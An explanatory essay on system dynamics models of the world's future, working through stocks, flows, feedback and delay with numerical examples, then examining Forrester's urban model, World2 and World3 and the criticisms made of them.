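# System dynamics models of the world's long-run future, from World3 to the present

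## Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

System dynamics is a method for simulating systems whose parts act on one another over time. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1950s to study companies. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the firm's hiring and layoff rules by hand and found that they could produce the cycle even without changes in the wider economy. He later modeled cities and, in 1971, the world.

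The best-known system dynamics model is World3, which a team at MIT wrote for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. It simulates population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows et al., 1972) reported that when the team ran the model with no major change in policy, growth stopped well before 2100 and a collapse followed.

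People have argued about that result ever since. Its defenders hold that population, capital and resources affect one another too strongly to be forecast separately. Critics reply that a model with so few variables for the whole planet, and so many uncertain numbers, is a poor guide to anything. Work on the model continues, and *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) refits World3 to historical data. The arithmetic behind the dispute is simple enough to do by hand.

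### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates or drains over time, such as a population, a set of factories or the ore in a mine. A flow is a rate that adds to or drains a stock, such as births per year or tonnes mined per year. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, compares the two with a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists the flows that changed them. He holds that every system consists only of these two kinds of variable. Models also include quantities such as output per person, but the computer recalculates these from the current stocks at each moment.

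A stock rises while its inflows exceed its outflows, falls while the outflows are larger, and holds steady when they match. So a stock can keep rising while its inflow shrinks, as long as the outflow is smaller. *Thinking in Systems* (2008), a primer by Donella Meadows, one of World3's builders, stresses that a stock cannot change abruptly even when its flows do, just as a bathtub takes time to empty after the drain is opened.

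### Feedback loops

Feedback exists when a stock influences its own flows. In a reinforcing loop, growth in a stock causes further growth. For example, a larger population has more children, who later have children of their own. A balancing loop counteracts a change in a stock, as when a larger population has more deaths each year. Most stocks of interest are in both kinds of loop, and their behaviour depends on which is stronger.

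In 2007 the world had 6.6 billion people, with about 21 births and about 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Births (the reinforcing loop) exceeded deaths (the balancing loop) by 12 per 1,000, which added about 79 million people a year. At that rate a population doubles in 58 years. If deaths rose to 30 per 1,000, the same two loops would produce a slow decline.

Physical capital works the same way, with investment in place of births and wear in place of deaths. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of Meadows's primer, describes an economy in which three units of capital yield one unit of output a year and owners reinvest a fifth of the output. Investment then adds one fifteenth of the capital stock each year. If capital lasts 15 years on average, one fifteenth also wears out each year, so the stock stays constant. The stock grows if capital lasts 20 years and shrinks if it lasts 10.

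### The general equation and one step of it

Every system dynamics model has the same general form:

ds/dt = f(t, s, θ)

Here s is the list of all the stocks, t is time, and θ is the list of parameters, the numbers that the modeller holds fixed during a run, such as the average lifetime of capital. The function f gives each stock's rate of change, which is its inflows minus its outflows. These rates depend on the time, the stocks and the parameters.

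Models of any size rarely have a solution on paper, so a computer moves forward in small steps. The simplest procedure is forward Euler integration. It treats the flows as constant for a short interval Δt:

s(t + Δt) = s(t) + Δt × f(t, s(t), θ)

The computer calculates the flows from the present stocks, adds them on, and repeats. More accurate procedures exist, but they share this logic.

### A worked example

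Take an industry that lives off a mine. Its capital starts at 10 units and the resource at 1,000. Each unit of capital extracts 1 unit of resource a year. Investment is 10% of capital times the fraction of the resource that remains, because the remaining ore gets poorer and leaves less to reinvest. Depreciation is 5% of capital a year. With K for capital and R for the resource:

dK/dt = 0.10 × K × (R / 1,000) − 0.05 × K

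dR/dt = −K

In the first one-year Euler step, investment is 0.10 × 10 × 1 = 1, depreciation is 0.5 and extraction is 10, so capital rises to 10.5 and the resource falls to 990. In the second year, investment is 0.10 × 10.5 × 0.99, or about 1.04, and depreciation is about 0.53, so capital rises to 11.01 and the resource falls to 979.5. Capital's growth rate falls from 5% in the first year to 4.9% in the second.

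This model is small enough to solve exactly. Let D be the amount depleted so far. Since D grows by K each year, dividing the first equation by K gives the change in capital per unit of resource extracted, which is 0.05 − 0.0001D. Summing that from zero gives:

K = 10 + 0.05D − 0.00005D²

Capital peaks at 22.5 units after about 29 years, when D reaches 500. Half the resource is gone by then, so investment (10% × ½) equals depreciation (5%). Euler's method with one-year steps gives a peak of 22.96 units, about 2% too high, and halving the step roughly halves the error.

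After the peak, capital falls, returning to 10 in year 57, when the resource runs out. The formula no longer applies after that because there is nothing left to extract. Investment is then zero, and capital wears out at 5% a year.

### What a single trend misses

Extrapolating this industry's early growth predicts its capital well for the first years but badly after that. Capital starts out growing at 5% a year, and a trend line at that rate gives 16.5 units for year 10, against a true 15.5. The same line gives about 42 for the peak year, nearly twice the true figure, and 176 for the year in which the mine runs out. Fitting a new line in year 10 to the average growth so far helps only a little, giving about 35 for the peak year. A better forecast needs data on the other stock, the resource left in the mine, because its depletion appears in the capital record only as a slight slowing of growth.

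A bigger mine changes less than one might expect.

| Initial resource | Peak capital | Year of peak | 5% trend for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 29 | 42 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 42 | 81 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 56 | 168 |

Each doubling of the resource delays the decline by 13 or 14 years, because an industry growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years and soon uses up the extra ore. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* describes a more detailed model of an oil company with the same pattern. The company's field would last 200 years at the initial rate of extraction, but extraction peaks after about 40 years, and each doubling of the field delays the peak by about 14 years.

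Meadows and colleagues used chromium as an example in 1972. Known reserves were 775 million tonnes and the world mined 1.85 million a year, so the reserves would last 420 years at constant use. But use was growing by 2.6% a year, and if that continued they would last 95 years. Both figures extend a single trend. The team then simulated a resource with a 400-year supply, in which costs rose as ore grades fell, and users switched to other metals as the price rose. Use rose, peaked and declined, and mining practically ended after 125 years. Doubling the reserves extended this to 145 years.

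An obvious weakness of the mine example is that the industry declines because the equations leave out any second mine, cheaper technique or substitute material. Anyone who thinks real industries have such options will want them in the model, and much of the later dispute over World3 is about how to represent them.

### Structure, parameters and behaviour modes

That objection is about the model's structure, meaning which variables it contains and which affect which. An objection to a parameter would be that depreciation is really 4%, for example. A model's behaviour mode is the general shape of its result (growth, levelling off, oscillation, or overshoot and collapse), regardless of exact dates and levels. In overshoot and collapse, a quantity grows past a level that can last, then declines steeply. The mine is an extreme case because its resource has no inflow, so no level of capital can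 last.

Meadows and colleagues explained behaviour modes with a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go takes exact data on the throw and the wind. They claimed only that World3 could predict this kind of general pattern. They also argued that the model's loop structure mattered much more than its exact numbers, and that even rather large changes in the data generally did not change the behaviour mode.

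In the mine example, capital rises and then falls over a fair range of depreciation rates. It peaks at 28 when depreciation is 4% and at 18 when it is 6%. At 10%, the growth phase disappears and capital shrinks from the start. A large enough change in a parameter can therefore change the behaviour mode, and how large it must be has to be tested on each model.

Some inputs to a model describe the shape of a relation between two variables. In the example, investment falls in a straight line as the resource runs down, but real relations are often curved, and the modeller may know the rough shape without having a formula. System dynamics handles this with a table function, a list of points between which the computer interpolates, usually in straight lines. *The Delft Method for System Dynamics* (Auping, d'Hont and colleagues, 2024) describes a port model in which a table links the share of land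 already occupied to the building of new terminals. Building must be zero when all the land is occupied.

To represent ore that stays rich for longer, a table could set the multiplier on investment at 1 when the resource is full, 0.8 when half remains and 0 when none does. Interpolating between these points gives 0.9 when three quarters remains. With this table, capital peaks at about 33, when 69% of the resource is gone, compared with 22.5 for the straight line. The mode of behavior is the same, but the industry is larger when the resource runs out and its income stops, with capital at 25 instead of 10.

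### Delay

A delay is the lag between a cause and its full effect. In a model it takes the form of extra stocks. If x is the true value of something and d is the value that people act on, a simple delay is:

dd/dt = (x − d) / τ

The perceived value d closes a fraction 1/τ of the remaining gap to x per unit of time. A time τ after a sudden change in x, it has covered 63% of the distance. For a sharper lag, modellers put several such stocks in a row and divide τ among them. Physical things need slightly different treatment, because none may be lost during the delay. Auping and colleagues give the example of staff in training. If training takes 10 months on average, a tenth of the trainees leave the stock each month, and everyone who enters eventually comes out.

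Delay makes a balancing loop prone to overcorrect. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* describes a car dealer whose sales rise permanently by 10%. She bases her orders on average sales over five days, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. Her stock of cars falls, then climbs too high because she ordered while earlier orders were still on the way, then falls again. The swings get much worse when she reacts faster, but die down when she spreads the correction over six days.

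When feedback is delayed, growing use of a resource can exceed the rate at which the resource renews itself. Suppose a fishery can replace 100 tonnes of fish a year and the catch grows by 5% a year. If the owners stop adding boats only when surveys show the fish declining, five years after the catch passed 100 tonnes, the catch will have reached about 128 tonnes. With a ten-year delay, it would reach 163. If the catch grew by only 1% a year, a five-year delay would take it to 105, so the overshoot depends on both the delay and the growth rate. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

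The damage continues after the signal arrives. The boats still exist, and every tonne caught above 100 reduces the breeding stock, so the sustainable catch may fall too. Pollution can behave similarly. Meadows and colleagues simulated a worldwide phase-out of the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. In the simulation, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall, and didn't return to its 1970 level until 1995.

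Overshoot of a renewable limit need not end in collapse. In the primer's fishery model, the fleet grows until scarce fish cut its profits, and in one run the catch overshoots slightly and then settles at a level it can hold indefinitely. With slightly better equipment, which keeps each boat's catch up as the fish thin out, the fishery oscillates instead of settling. Still better equipment lets the boats cover their costs until hardly any fish remain, and both fish and fleet collapse. All three runs have the same feedback loops and differ only in how much each boat catches at a given density of fish, which is enough to change the behaviour mode.

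## Forrester's case for modelling whole systems, and the first world model

Forrester worked in control engineering before he turned to social questions. He arrived at MIT in 1939 as a graduate student and worked on servomechanisms, devices that move something towards a target by measuring the remaining error and correcting it. A servomechanism is a balancing loop, and delay can make it overcorrect. Forrester later built the largest digital computer of its time and invented a form of memory that dominated the industry for 20 years, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012).

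In 1956 Forrester moved to MIT's management school, where he traced hiring cycles like General Electric's to the same fault, managers reacting too late or too strongly to changes in sales or inventory. His book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) turned this analysis into a general method for companies and replaced hand calculation with a computer.

### The city model

In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, became a professor at MIT and moved into the office next to Forrester's. Their conversations led to *Urban Dynamics* (1969), a model of a city with nine stocks: three kinds of business (new, mature and declining), three kinds of housing (premium, worker and underemployed), and the three groups of people who live in that housing. Businesses and buildings decline with age. Worker housing, for example, lasts about 50 years before it becomes housing for the underemployed. The Harvard Crimson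 (1971) described a 250-year run in which the city takes the first 100 years to fill its land.

Forrester tested four common remedies for poor inner cities: job creation, job training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), he reported that all four ranged from ineffective to harmful, even for the poor. He argued that industrial buildings provide fewer jobs as they age, while aging houses are occupied by poorer people at higher densities. Cheap housing therefore attracts more people than the city can employ, and they keep coming until living standards fall far enough to stop them. New low-cost housing draws in still more people and takes up land that employers could use. Forrester recommended demolishing some of the old housing and giving the land to industry. The resulting housing shortage would keep too many newcomers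 from arriving and undoing the recovery.

This rests on a general claim that people move to more attractive places until crowding, unemployment or crime cancels the advantage, so no city can keep offering a given class of people a much better life than the rest of the country does.

That claim reveals a gap in the urban model. If a housing shortage keeps poor people out of a revived city, they live somewhere else, which the model does not simulate. People arrive from and leave for an outside environment that their movement does not affect. Forrester held that the existing poor residents could stay, and that urban programmes succeed only if they raise the average quality of life in the whole country. Testing the second point required a model of more than a single city.

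### From Bern to World2

Forrester got the chance to build a model of the world when he addressed a Club of Rome meeting in Bern on 29 and 30 June 1970. He sketched the model on the flight home. Hecox (1976) writes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that Forrester had turned the sketch into a first version, World1, by the time Club members came to MIT on 20 July. The Club then set up a one-year, $250,000 project at MIT with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, led the project, which produced World3. Forrester separately expanded World1 into World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* (1971).

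Forrester had no time to collect data in those three weeks, but he believed that people already had most of the information they needed about social systems and failed to see what it implied.

### The argument of 1971

*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* grew out of Forrester's testimony to a congressional subcommittee in October 1970. It starts from the claim that everyone uses models to make decisions. A person's mental picture of a city or a country contains only selected concepts and relationships, and legislators who pass a housing law rely on beliefs about how builders and tenants will respond. The claim is close to true by definition. It is a good reply to people who say that society is too poorly understood to model, since they are usually willing to pass laws that rely on mental models of it. But it doesn't show that a computer model will be better than the beliefs it replaces.

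Forrester supported the change with a comparison to engineering. He argued that no company sells a new appliance without laboratory tests, so governments should test laws on a model before enacting them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prototype appliance can fail in ways its designers never imagined, whereas a simulation contains only what the modeller put in. The Systems Thinker's *The Next Great Frontier*, a later version of the comparison, describes engineers who simulate a new type of chemical plant and then build a small pilot plant as well. Something similar is possible for a city, but not for the world. According to *A Systemic Shift*, a history of the urban model and its diagrams, the US housing department sponsored a pilot of Forrester's urban methods in Lowell, Massachusetts.

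In Forrester's experience as a consultant, people in troubled companies could accurately describe their own circumstances, aims and policies, but they misjudged the policies' combined effect. When he combined those policies in a model, they often turned out to be causing the trouble. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, reports research showing that people find feedback, stocks and flows, and delays highly counterintuitive, which supports Forrester's claim about misjudged effects with evidence beyond his own cases.

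The part about causes is less convincing outside a company. A manager knows the firm's ordering rule because she applies it every week. World2 needs a number for how the world's birth rate would respond to pollution at forty times its 1970 level, and nobody has comparable knowledge of that.

Forrester then argued that a computer traces the consequences of stated assumptions "without doubt or error", which is correct apart from small integration errors. He also said that computer models totally eliminate the uncertainty about how the parts of a system interact, but this is true only of the system in the model. If the modeller has left out a link or given one the wrong strength, the computer will trace the wrong interactions just as reliably.

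Forrester concluded that policies aimed at symptoms tend to fail. He wrote that social systems resist most interventions and have only a few points where a change has much effect, and that people usually push these in the wrong direction. He also argued that policies that help within five to ten years tend to do harm later. These conclusions require balancing loops strong enough to cancel the intervention, and don't follow merely from people being bad at tracing consequences. In the urban model, migration cancels the benefit of the housing programme, which could do lasting good if migration were weaker. Evidence is needed to establish how strong the loops are in a real city.

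The argument so far supports explicit models of any size, since writing assumptions down and simulating them is as useful for a warehouse as for a planet. The case for a single model of everything also depends on the claim that population, industry, resources and pollution affect one another too strongly to study apart. Forrester's main reason was that solving a problem in one part of a system tends to create another elsewhere, and that what is good for a city may be bad for the country. The urban model, which leaves out the world outside the city, is a fair example. But as a model's boundary widens, each variable covers more unlike things, and fewer people know first-hand how it behaves.

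### How World2 works

World2 has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the fraction of capital devoted to agriculture. Most of its flows consist of a normal rate multiplied by several factors that depend on conditions elsewhere in the model. WorldDynamics, an online reconstruction, lists all 43 equations. The one for births is:

births per year = P × b × m₁(food) × m₂(material standard of living) × m₃(crowding) × m₄(pollution)

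P is the population and b is the normal number of births per person per year. Each multiplier m is a table function of a ratio that equals 1 under normal conditions. Three of the tables contain these points:

| Ratio to normal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Material standard of living | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Crowding | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

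The pollution multiplier is about 1 at the 1970 pollution level, 0.9 at ten times that level and 0.25 at forty times. Suppose food per person is 1.5 times normal, living standards and crowding are both twice normal, and pollution is ten times the 1970 level. The birth rate is then 1.3 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.9 times normal. If pollution rises to forty times the 1970 level and nothing else changes, the birth rate falls to a quarter of normal.

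World2 calculates deaths with the same kind of equation. Pollution at 20 times the 1970 level doubles the death rate, and pollution at 60 times that level multiplies it by about nine. Prosperity makes population grow faster in the model. Doubling both food and living standards cuts the death rate to 35% of normal and raises the birth rate by 36%, because the extra food multiplies births by 1.6 while the higher living standards multiply them by 0.85.

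Resources have no inflow, as in the mine example, and depletion makes capital less productive. When half the resources are gone, a unit of capital outside agriculture contributes half as much to living standards.

### What the runs showed

Forrester started the model in 1900 and adjusted it to reproduce the conditions of 1970, so its match with the 1970 figures is not evidence that the model is right. For each policy run, he changed one or more of the normal rates in 1970.

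| Change in normal rates from 1970 | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Quality of life peaks in the 1950s; resource depletion depresses capital; population stops growing by 2020, then slowly declines |
| Resource use −75% | Pollution crisis; population peaks in 2030 and falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years |
| Investment +20% | Pollution crisis before resources run short |
| Investment +20%, births −50% | Quality of life rises for 30 years; population falls, then grows again; the pollution crisis comes at about the same time |
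| Investment +20%, resource use −75% | Population collapses slightly sooner and more severely |
| Investment +20%, resource use −75%, pollution −50% | Crisis comes 20 years later, after population has grown 25% larger |
| Investment −40%, births −50%, pollution −50%, resource use −75%, food −20% | Population stabilises; quality of life rises by about 50%; pollution stays near its 1970 level |

In reality, population was still growing after 2020, so the first run was wrong at least about the date.

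The pollution crises come largely from the model's table of pollution removal times. The environment takes less than a year on average to remove pollution at the 1970 level, 5 years at 20 times that level and 20 years at 60 times. If the amount present in 1970 is one unit, dividing each amount by its removal time shows that the environment removes about 1.3 units a year at the 1970 level, a maximum of 4 at 10 to 20 times that level, and only 3 at 60 times. Once the world generates more than 4 units a year, pollution keeps rising until population or capital falls, and removal slows down as pollution rises. Doubling capital per person triples the pollution that each person generates, so industrial growth soon brings the model close to that maximum.

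Saving resources therefore makes the outcome in World2 worse, because capital keeps growing until pollution passes the ceiling. The result shows how one limit can hide another, but the severity of the collapse depends on a table of seven numbers. Hecox describes the model's relationships as partly empirical and partly intuitive.

The result of the birth-control run also follows from the tables. Halving the normal birth rate leaves more food and capital for each person, which raises births and lowers deaths until population grows again. Forrester took this as a warning that birth control might be self-defeating, but the result could equally be a reason to doubt the food table.

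Forrester defined quality of life as an index, the product of scores for material goods, food, crowding and pollution. No other variable in the model depends on it. Doubling the crowding ratio, with all else equal, cuts the index by 45%. The finding that quality of life peaked in the 1950s therefore partly reflects Forrester's assumption about how much people mind crowding.

Forrester treated the last run in the table as a guide to policy. According to American Scientist, he recommended in testimony to Congress that investment in industry and food production be curtailed to slow population growth. He doubted that people would accept such policies without years of argument.

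### Politics and the appeal of simulation

Forrester used the urban model to argue against job programmes, subsidies and public housing. His conclusions suited opponents of government spending, and the libertarian magazine Reason reprinted the 1971 paper. Ben Recht (2026) writes in *Limits to Simulated Growth* that a dispassionate observer might say that Forrester's simulation "matched his politics", but that Forrester saw only the power of modelling. Recht adds that if small changes in a system can have unexpected consequences, a single poor modelling choice can too.

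Recht overstates World2's result when he says that Forrester predicted the end of the world by 2071. The basic run shows a gradual decline, and the catastrophes follow from particular changes in policy. Recht's charge about politics also fits World2 less well than the urban model, because cutting investment by 40% and ending economic growth are not libertarian policies. A better explanation for both models may be that Forrester expected well-meant interventions to backfire and built models in which they did.

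To explain why such models persuade, Recht draws on the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that simulations often captivate people because designers built the software to do so, for particular purposes. Someone who can change the settings and watch different futures unfold comes to trust the simulated world, even though all those futures rest on the same structure. Recht thinks Forrester underrated this effect. Forrester saw computer models as a way to make mental models explicit, but overlooked that they also gave policymakers new ones.

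Baker's best-known example is the computer game SimCity. Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019) quotes his account of how Will Wright, the game's designer, used *Urban Dynamics* to turn static maps of buildings and roads into a growing city. Millions of players learned how cities work from the game's rules, which few of them had seen.

Forrester answered such criticism by arguing that a computer model is easier to correct than a mental one. People can check written assumptions against the evidence and change them, while the assumptions in a political argument usually stay hidden. In *World Dynamics* he asked anyone who thought they had a better model to present it in the same detail, so that people could compare the two.

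World2 largely bears him out. Its equations are public, and Wolfram's *World2* is one of several versions that anyone with the software can run. A reader who doubts that abundant food raises the birth rate can set the food multiplier to 1 for every ratio above 1. Doubling food and living standards then lowers births by 15% instead of raising them by 36%. It is hard to test a politician's intuition about housing as precisely. Hicks (2021), in *Leftist dynamics for city simulation games*, applied the same approach to games, returning to Baker's criticism and asking what other rules could replace the libertarian ones that Wright took from Forrester.

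Inspecting a model is less useful for finding what it leaves out. Baker pointed out, in a passage that Glitch quotes, that Forrester's city had no neighbourhoods, suburbs or racial conflict. No equation in the model would alert a reader to these omissions. Readers can also overlook a choice that the model does show. *A Systemic Shift* argues that the tidy diagrams in *Urban Dynamics* made political beliefs look like neutral engineering, and the model's standard for a good city, economic success, is one such belief.

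Forrester also asked too much of critics when he challenged them to produce a rival model. A critic who doesn't know the right numbers can still show that the pollution table has no data behind it, and the conclusion may then be that nobody can yet say how severe a pollution crisis would be. In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus made the lack of data his main criticism of World2.

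## How World3 works and what it leaves out

World3 covers the same subjects as World2 in far more detail. Wolfram's *World3*, a translation of the model's 2004 edition, explains that the MIT team split Forrester's single population stock into age groups and divided capital between industry, services and agriculture. The team published the equations in a 637-page technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974), and included none of them in *The Limits to Growth*. WorldDynamics lists all 149 equations.

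Only 12 of World3's equations update physical stocks, by American Scientist's count. Four of these stocks are for population, two for industrial and service capital, four for farmland and its fertility, and one each for resources and pollution. Delays add another 17 stocks. Most of the remaining equations calculate intermediate quantities, such as food per person.

### Population

The four age groups are 0–14, 15–44, 45–64, and 65 and over. Births add to the youngest group, survivors move up as they age, and deaths reduce all four.

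births per year = F × (people aged 15–44) × 0.5 / L

F is total fertility, the number of children a woman has in her life. The factor 0.5 is the share of women, and L is the length of the reproductive years. Death rates for each group come from tables of life expectancy, which has its own equation:

life expectancy = N × m₁(food) × m₂(health services) × m₃(pollution) × m₄(crowding)

N is a normal value and each m is a multiplier. The food multiplier is 1 at subsistence, 1.2 at twice that amount and 0.5 at half. In the early decades of a run, $20 of health services per person a year multiplies life expectancy by 1.1. After a fixed date, the same spending multiplies it by 1.4, so one improvement in medicine is built into the model.

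The modelers chose to multiply the factors that affect life expectancy rather than add them. Under multiplication alone, life expectancy would fall to zero if food did, whereas in a sum the other factors would still count. According to American Scientist, World3 avoids absurd results by keeping life expectancy between 20 and 80 years.

Fertility lies between a biological maximum M and the number of births that parents want, D, depending on how effective birth control is (e):

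F = M × (1 − e) + D × e

If women could have at most 10 children, want 4 and use birth control that is 90% effective, they have 4.6 on average. The number they want falls as industry grows. To represent the changing social norm, World3 multiplies desired family size by 1.25 when there is no industrial output and by 0.75 when output reaches $800 per person. Parents also want extra births when they expect some children to die. They aim for 1.4 births per wanted child at a perceived life expectancy of 30 years, and 1.05 at 70 years. In World2, doubling food and living standards raised the birth rate, but in World3 prosperity eventually lowers it.

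### Capital

K is industrial capital and Q is industrial output per year:

dK/dt = s × Q − K / T

Q = K × (1 − c) × u / v

T is the average lifetime of capital, and s is the share of output that industry reinvests. The capital-output ratio v is the amount of capital needed for one unit of yearly output. The share of capital allocated to obtaining resources is c, and the fraction of capital in use is u.

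Reinvestment gets the output left after consumption, agriculture and services take their shares. Consumption takes a fixed share. Agriculture takes 10% of output when food per person is at the desired level and 20% when it is at half that level, and services follow the same rule. If food and services per person both fall to half the desired level, agriculture and services together take 40% of output instead of 20%, and the extra 20% comes out of reinvestment.

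Labour has little effect on output in World3. It limits output only when there are more jobs than workers, and even three jobs per worker would leave just 10% of capital idle. In 1982 Donella Meadows named the weak role of labour, the rule that investment gets whatever output is left over, and the fixed capital-output ratio as the structural assumptions she found most doubtful.

Service capital (schools, hospitals, houses and banks) also has a fixed ratio of capital to output. Some of its output goes to health care and birth control, which in turn affect deaths and births.

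### Agriculture

The agricultural stocks are arable land, land that farmers could still develop, land under cities and factories, and soil fertility. Food production is:

food = yield × arable land × fraction harvested × (1 − losses)

World3 calculates yield by multiplying soil fertility by factors for farm inputs, such as fertilizer, and for air pollution. Costa-Alves and colleagues explain that the model measures food in kilograms of vegetable equivalent, counting one kilogram of meat as seven.

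Developing new farmland and adding inputs to existing land both become more expensive as they expand. The first $40 of inputs per hectare triples the yield, but it takes $200 to reach 5.4 times the original yield and $1,000 to reach ten times. Developing a hectare costs $1,500 when half of the potential farmland is still undeveloped, and $7,400 when only a tenth is. The model shifts agricultural investment towards whichever option produces more extra food per dollar.

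Intensive farming also wears land out. When yields reach four times the soil's original fertility, farmland lasts only 16% as long as normal.

Pollution lowers fertility directly. At ten times the 1970 pollution level, soil loses 10% of its fertility each year, while recovery closes part of the gap to the original level. Fertility settles where loss equals recovery:

fertility = original fertility / (1 + loss rate × recovery time)

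When food is at subsistence, farmers spend 4% of their inputs on maintaining the soil, and its recovery time is 8 years. Fertility then settles at 56% of its original level. If hunger leads farmers to stop maintaining the soil, the recovery time rises to 20 years and fertility falls towards 33% of the original level.

### Nonrenewable resources

As in World2, the resource stock has no inflow:

dR/dt = −population × resource use per person

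Resource use per person depends on industrial output per person and is scaled so that the 1970 world average is about 1. As output rises from $200 to $600 per person, use rises from 0.85 to 4.4, proportionally faster than output. Use then grows more slowly and levels off at 7, roughly the American level in 1970.

Meadows and colleagues assumed that the world in 1970 had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Wolfram gives the starting stock as a trillion units, about 95% of which remained in 1970. At the resource table's rate of about 1.1 units per person a year, 3.5 billion people would use up the remaining stock in about 245 years, close to the assumed 250.

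### Persistent pollution

Industry generates pollution in proportion to its use of resources, and farms generate it in proportion to their inputs. After a delay, the pollution appears in the environment, which removes it at this rate:

removal = pollution / (1.4 × half-life)

The factor 1.4 converts a half-life into an average lifetime. The half-life lengthens as pollution builds up, reaching 11 times its 1970 value when pollution is 251 times the 1970 level. Together, the table and the equation imply that the environment removes about 7 times as much pollution as in 1970 when the pollution level is ten times higher, about 20 times as much when it is a hundred times higher, and never more than 25 times as much. World2 was harsher, with removal peaking at about three times the 1970 rate and then falling.

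In World3, pollution harms people mostly through their food. At ten times the 1970 level, pollution directly shortens lives by only 1%, but the soil loses a tenth of its fertility each year. The direct reduction in lifespan reaches 15% at fifty times the 1970 level and 80% at a hundred times. Thissen (1978), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, also singled out pollution's effect on food production when he analysed the model's possible equilibria.

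### The loops

In World3, two reinforcing loops drive growth, one through births and one through investment. Costa-Alves and colleagues count five feedbacks that restrain these loops: mortality, depreciation, land erosion, pollution damage and resource depletion.

Mortality rises with population because more people share the same food. Another balancing loop partly offsets this, because a food shortage shifts industrial output towards farming and food production rises again. But industry then has less to reinvest, and the extra farm inputs add to pollution and erosion. The shift can therefore relieve hunger for a decade but weaken the economy that supplies those inputs.

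Industrial growth limits itself in two ways. It uses up resources, which leaves less capital to produce goods, and it creates pollution, which reduces harvests, so more industrial output has to go to agriculture. It also slows population growth by reducing family size.

Some reinforcing loops that are harmless in good times speed up a decline. Falling food supplies reduce soil maintenance, which lowers soil fertility and reduces the food supply further.

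Meadows and colleagues held either population or capital constant while the other kept growing, to test whether one growth loop was enough to cause collapse. The model still overshot and collapsed.

### From depletion to decline

Thissen found that the capital and resource subsystem makes all the others grow and decline with it. Its central link is a table that gives c, the share of industrial capital used to obtain resources, for each fraction of the resource that remains.

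In the simple economy described earlier, three units of capital yield one unit of output a year, owners reinvest a fifth of that output, and capital lasts 20 years. These values are illustrative, but the capital shares in the second column come from World3. With 100 units of capital, all in use, yearly output is 100 × (1 − c) / 3 and yearly depreciation is 5.

| Resource remaining | Share of capital obtaining resources | Industrial output | Investment | Net change in capital |
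|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 31.7 | 6.3 | +1.3 |
| 50% | 10% | 30.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| 40% | 20% | 26.7 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| 30% | 50% | 16.7 | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| 20% | 70% | 10.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

Output per unit of capital does not fall while this economy uses up the first 40% of the resource. It then falls by 16% as the remaining share drops from 60% to 40%, and by more than 60% as the share drops from 40% to 20%. Capital stops growing when about 38% of the resource remains, because a quarter of capital is then used to obtain resources and investment only just covers depreciation.

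World3 makes the fall steeper than the table suggests. The table holds reinvestment at a fifth of output, but in the full model agriculture and services take larger shares of output as food and services run short. Less capital also reduces farm inputs, which lowers yields, so the decline spreads from industry to the rest of the model even while a third of the resource is still in the ground.

### Where the delays enter

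World3 models its most important delays as three stocks in a row. These delays apply to pollution on its way into the environment, the effect of industrial growth on family size, perceived life expectancy, and the provision of birth control. Most of a change does not come through at first. If the delay averages 20 years, 19% of a sudden change has come through after 10 years, 58% after 20 and 94% after 40.

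Steady growth makes this worse. If factories and farms generate 4% more pollution every year, then with a 20-year delay of this kind, only about half as much pollution appears in a given year as is generated. When the damage becomes serious, pollution that will appear later is already being generated at about twice the rate at which it is appearing.

Age structure delays the effect of lower fertility on population growth, without any special equation. A population that has been growing fast has many children, so it keeps growing as they become parents, even if each couple has only two children. Meadows and colleagues tested perfect birth control and a desired family size of two from 1975, and population still grew well past the level it held when they set births equal to deaths.

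The four age groups represent this crudely. Each year one fifteenth of the surviving children move into the next group, whatever their age. A few babies therefore join the childbearing group within a year of birth, while about 7% of each year's babies, ignoring deaths, are still counted as children 40 years later. This blurs a baby boom but has less effect on slow trends.

The team thought families might take a generation or two to adjust to industrialization. The equations also allow this adjustment to reverse, so a long industrial decline would gradually bring back the desire for large families. The reversal is much less certain, because the evidence for this relationship comes mainly from countries that were getting richer or from comparisons between rich and poor ones.

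### Where the numbers came from

World3 has more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, according to American Scientist. To set them, Meadows and colleagues consulted specialists and the literature in fields such as demography, agronomy and geology. They used global data where it existed and typical local data otherwise. They said that knowledge of the causal links ranged from complete ignorance to extreme accuracy.

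The curve for resource use was among the better supported. Two of its points are the world average and the United States in 1970, when Americans produced about $1,600 of industrial output per person and used about seven times the world average of resources. Between those points, the curve's shape is based on steel use in different countries and on past American consumption of steel and copper. To apply the curve to the future, the team had to assume that poorer countries would consume resources as the United States had.

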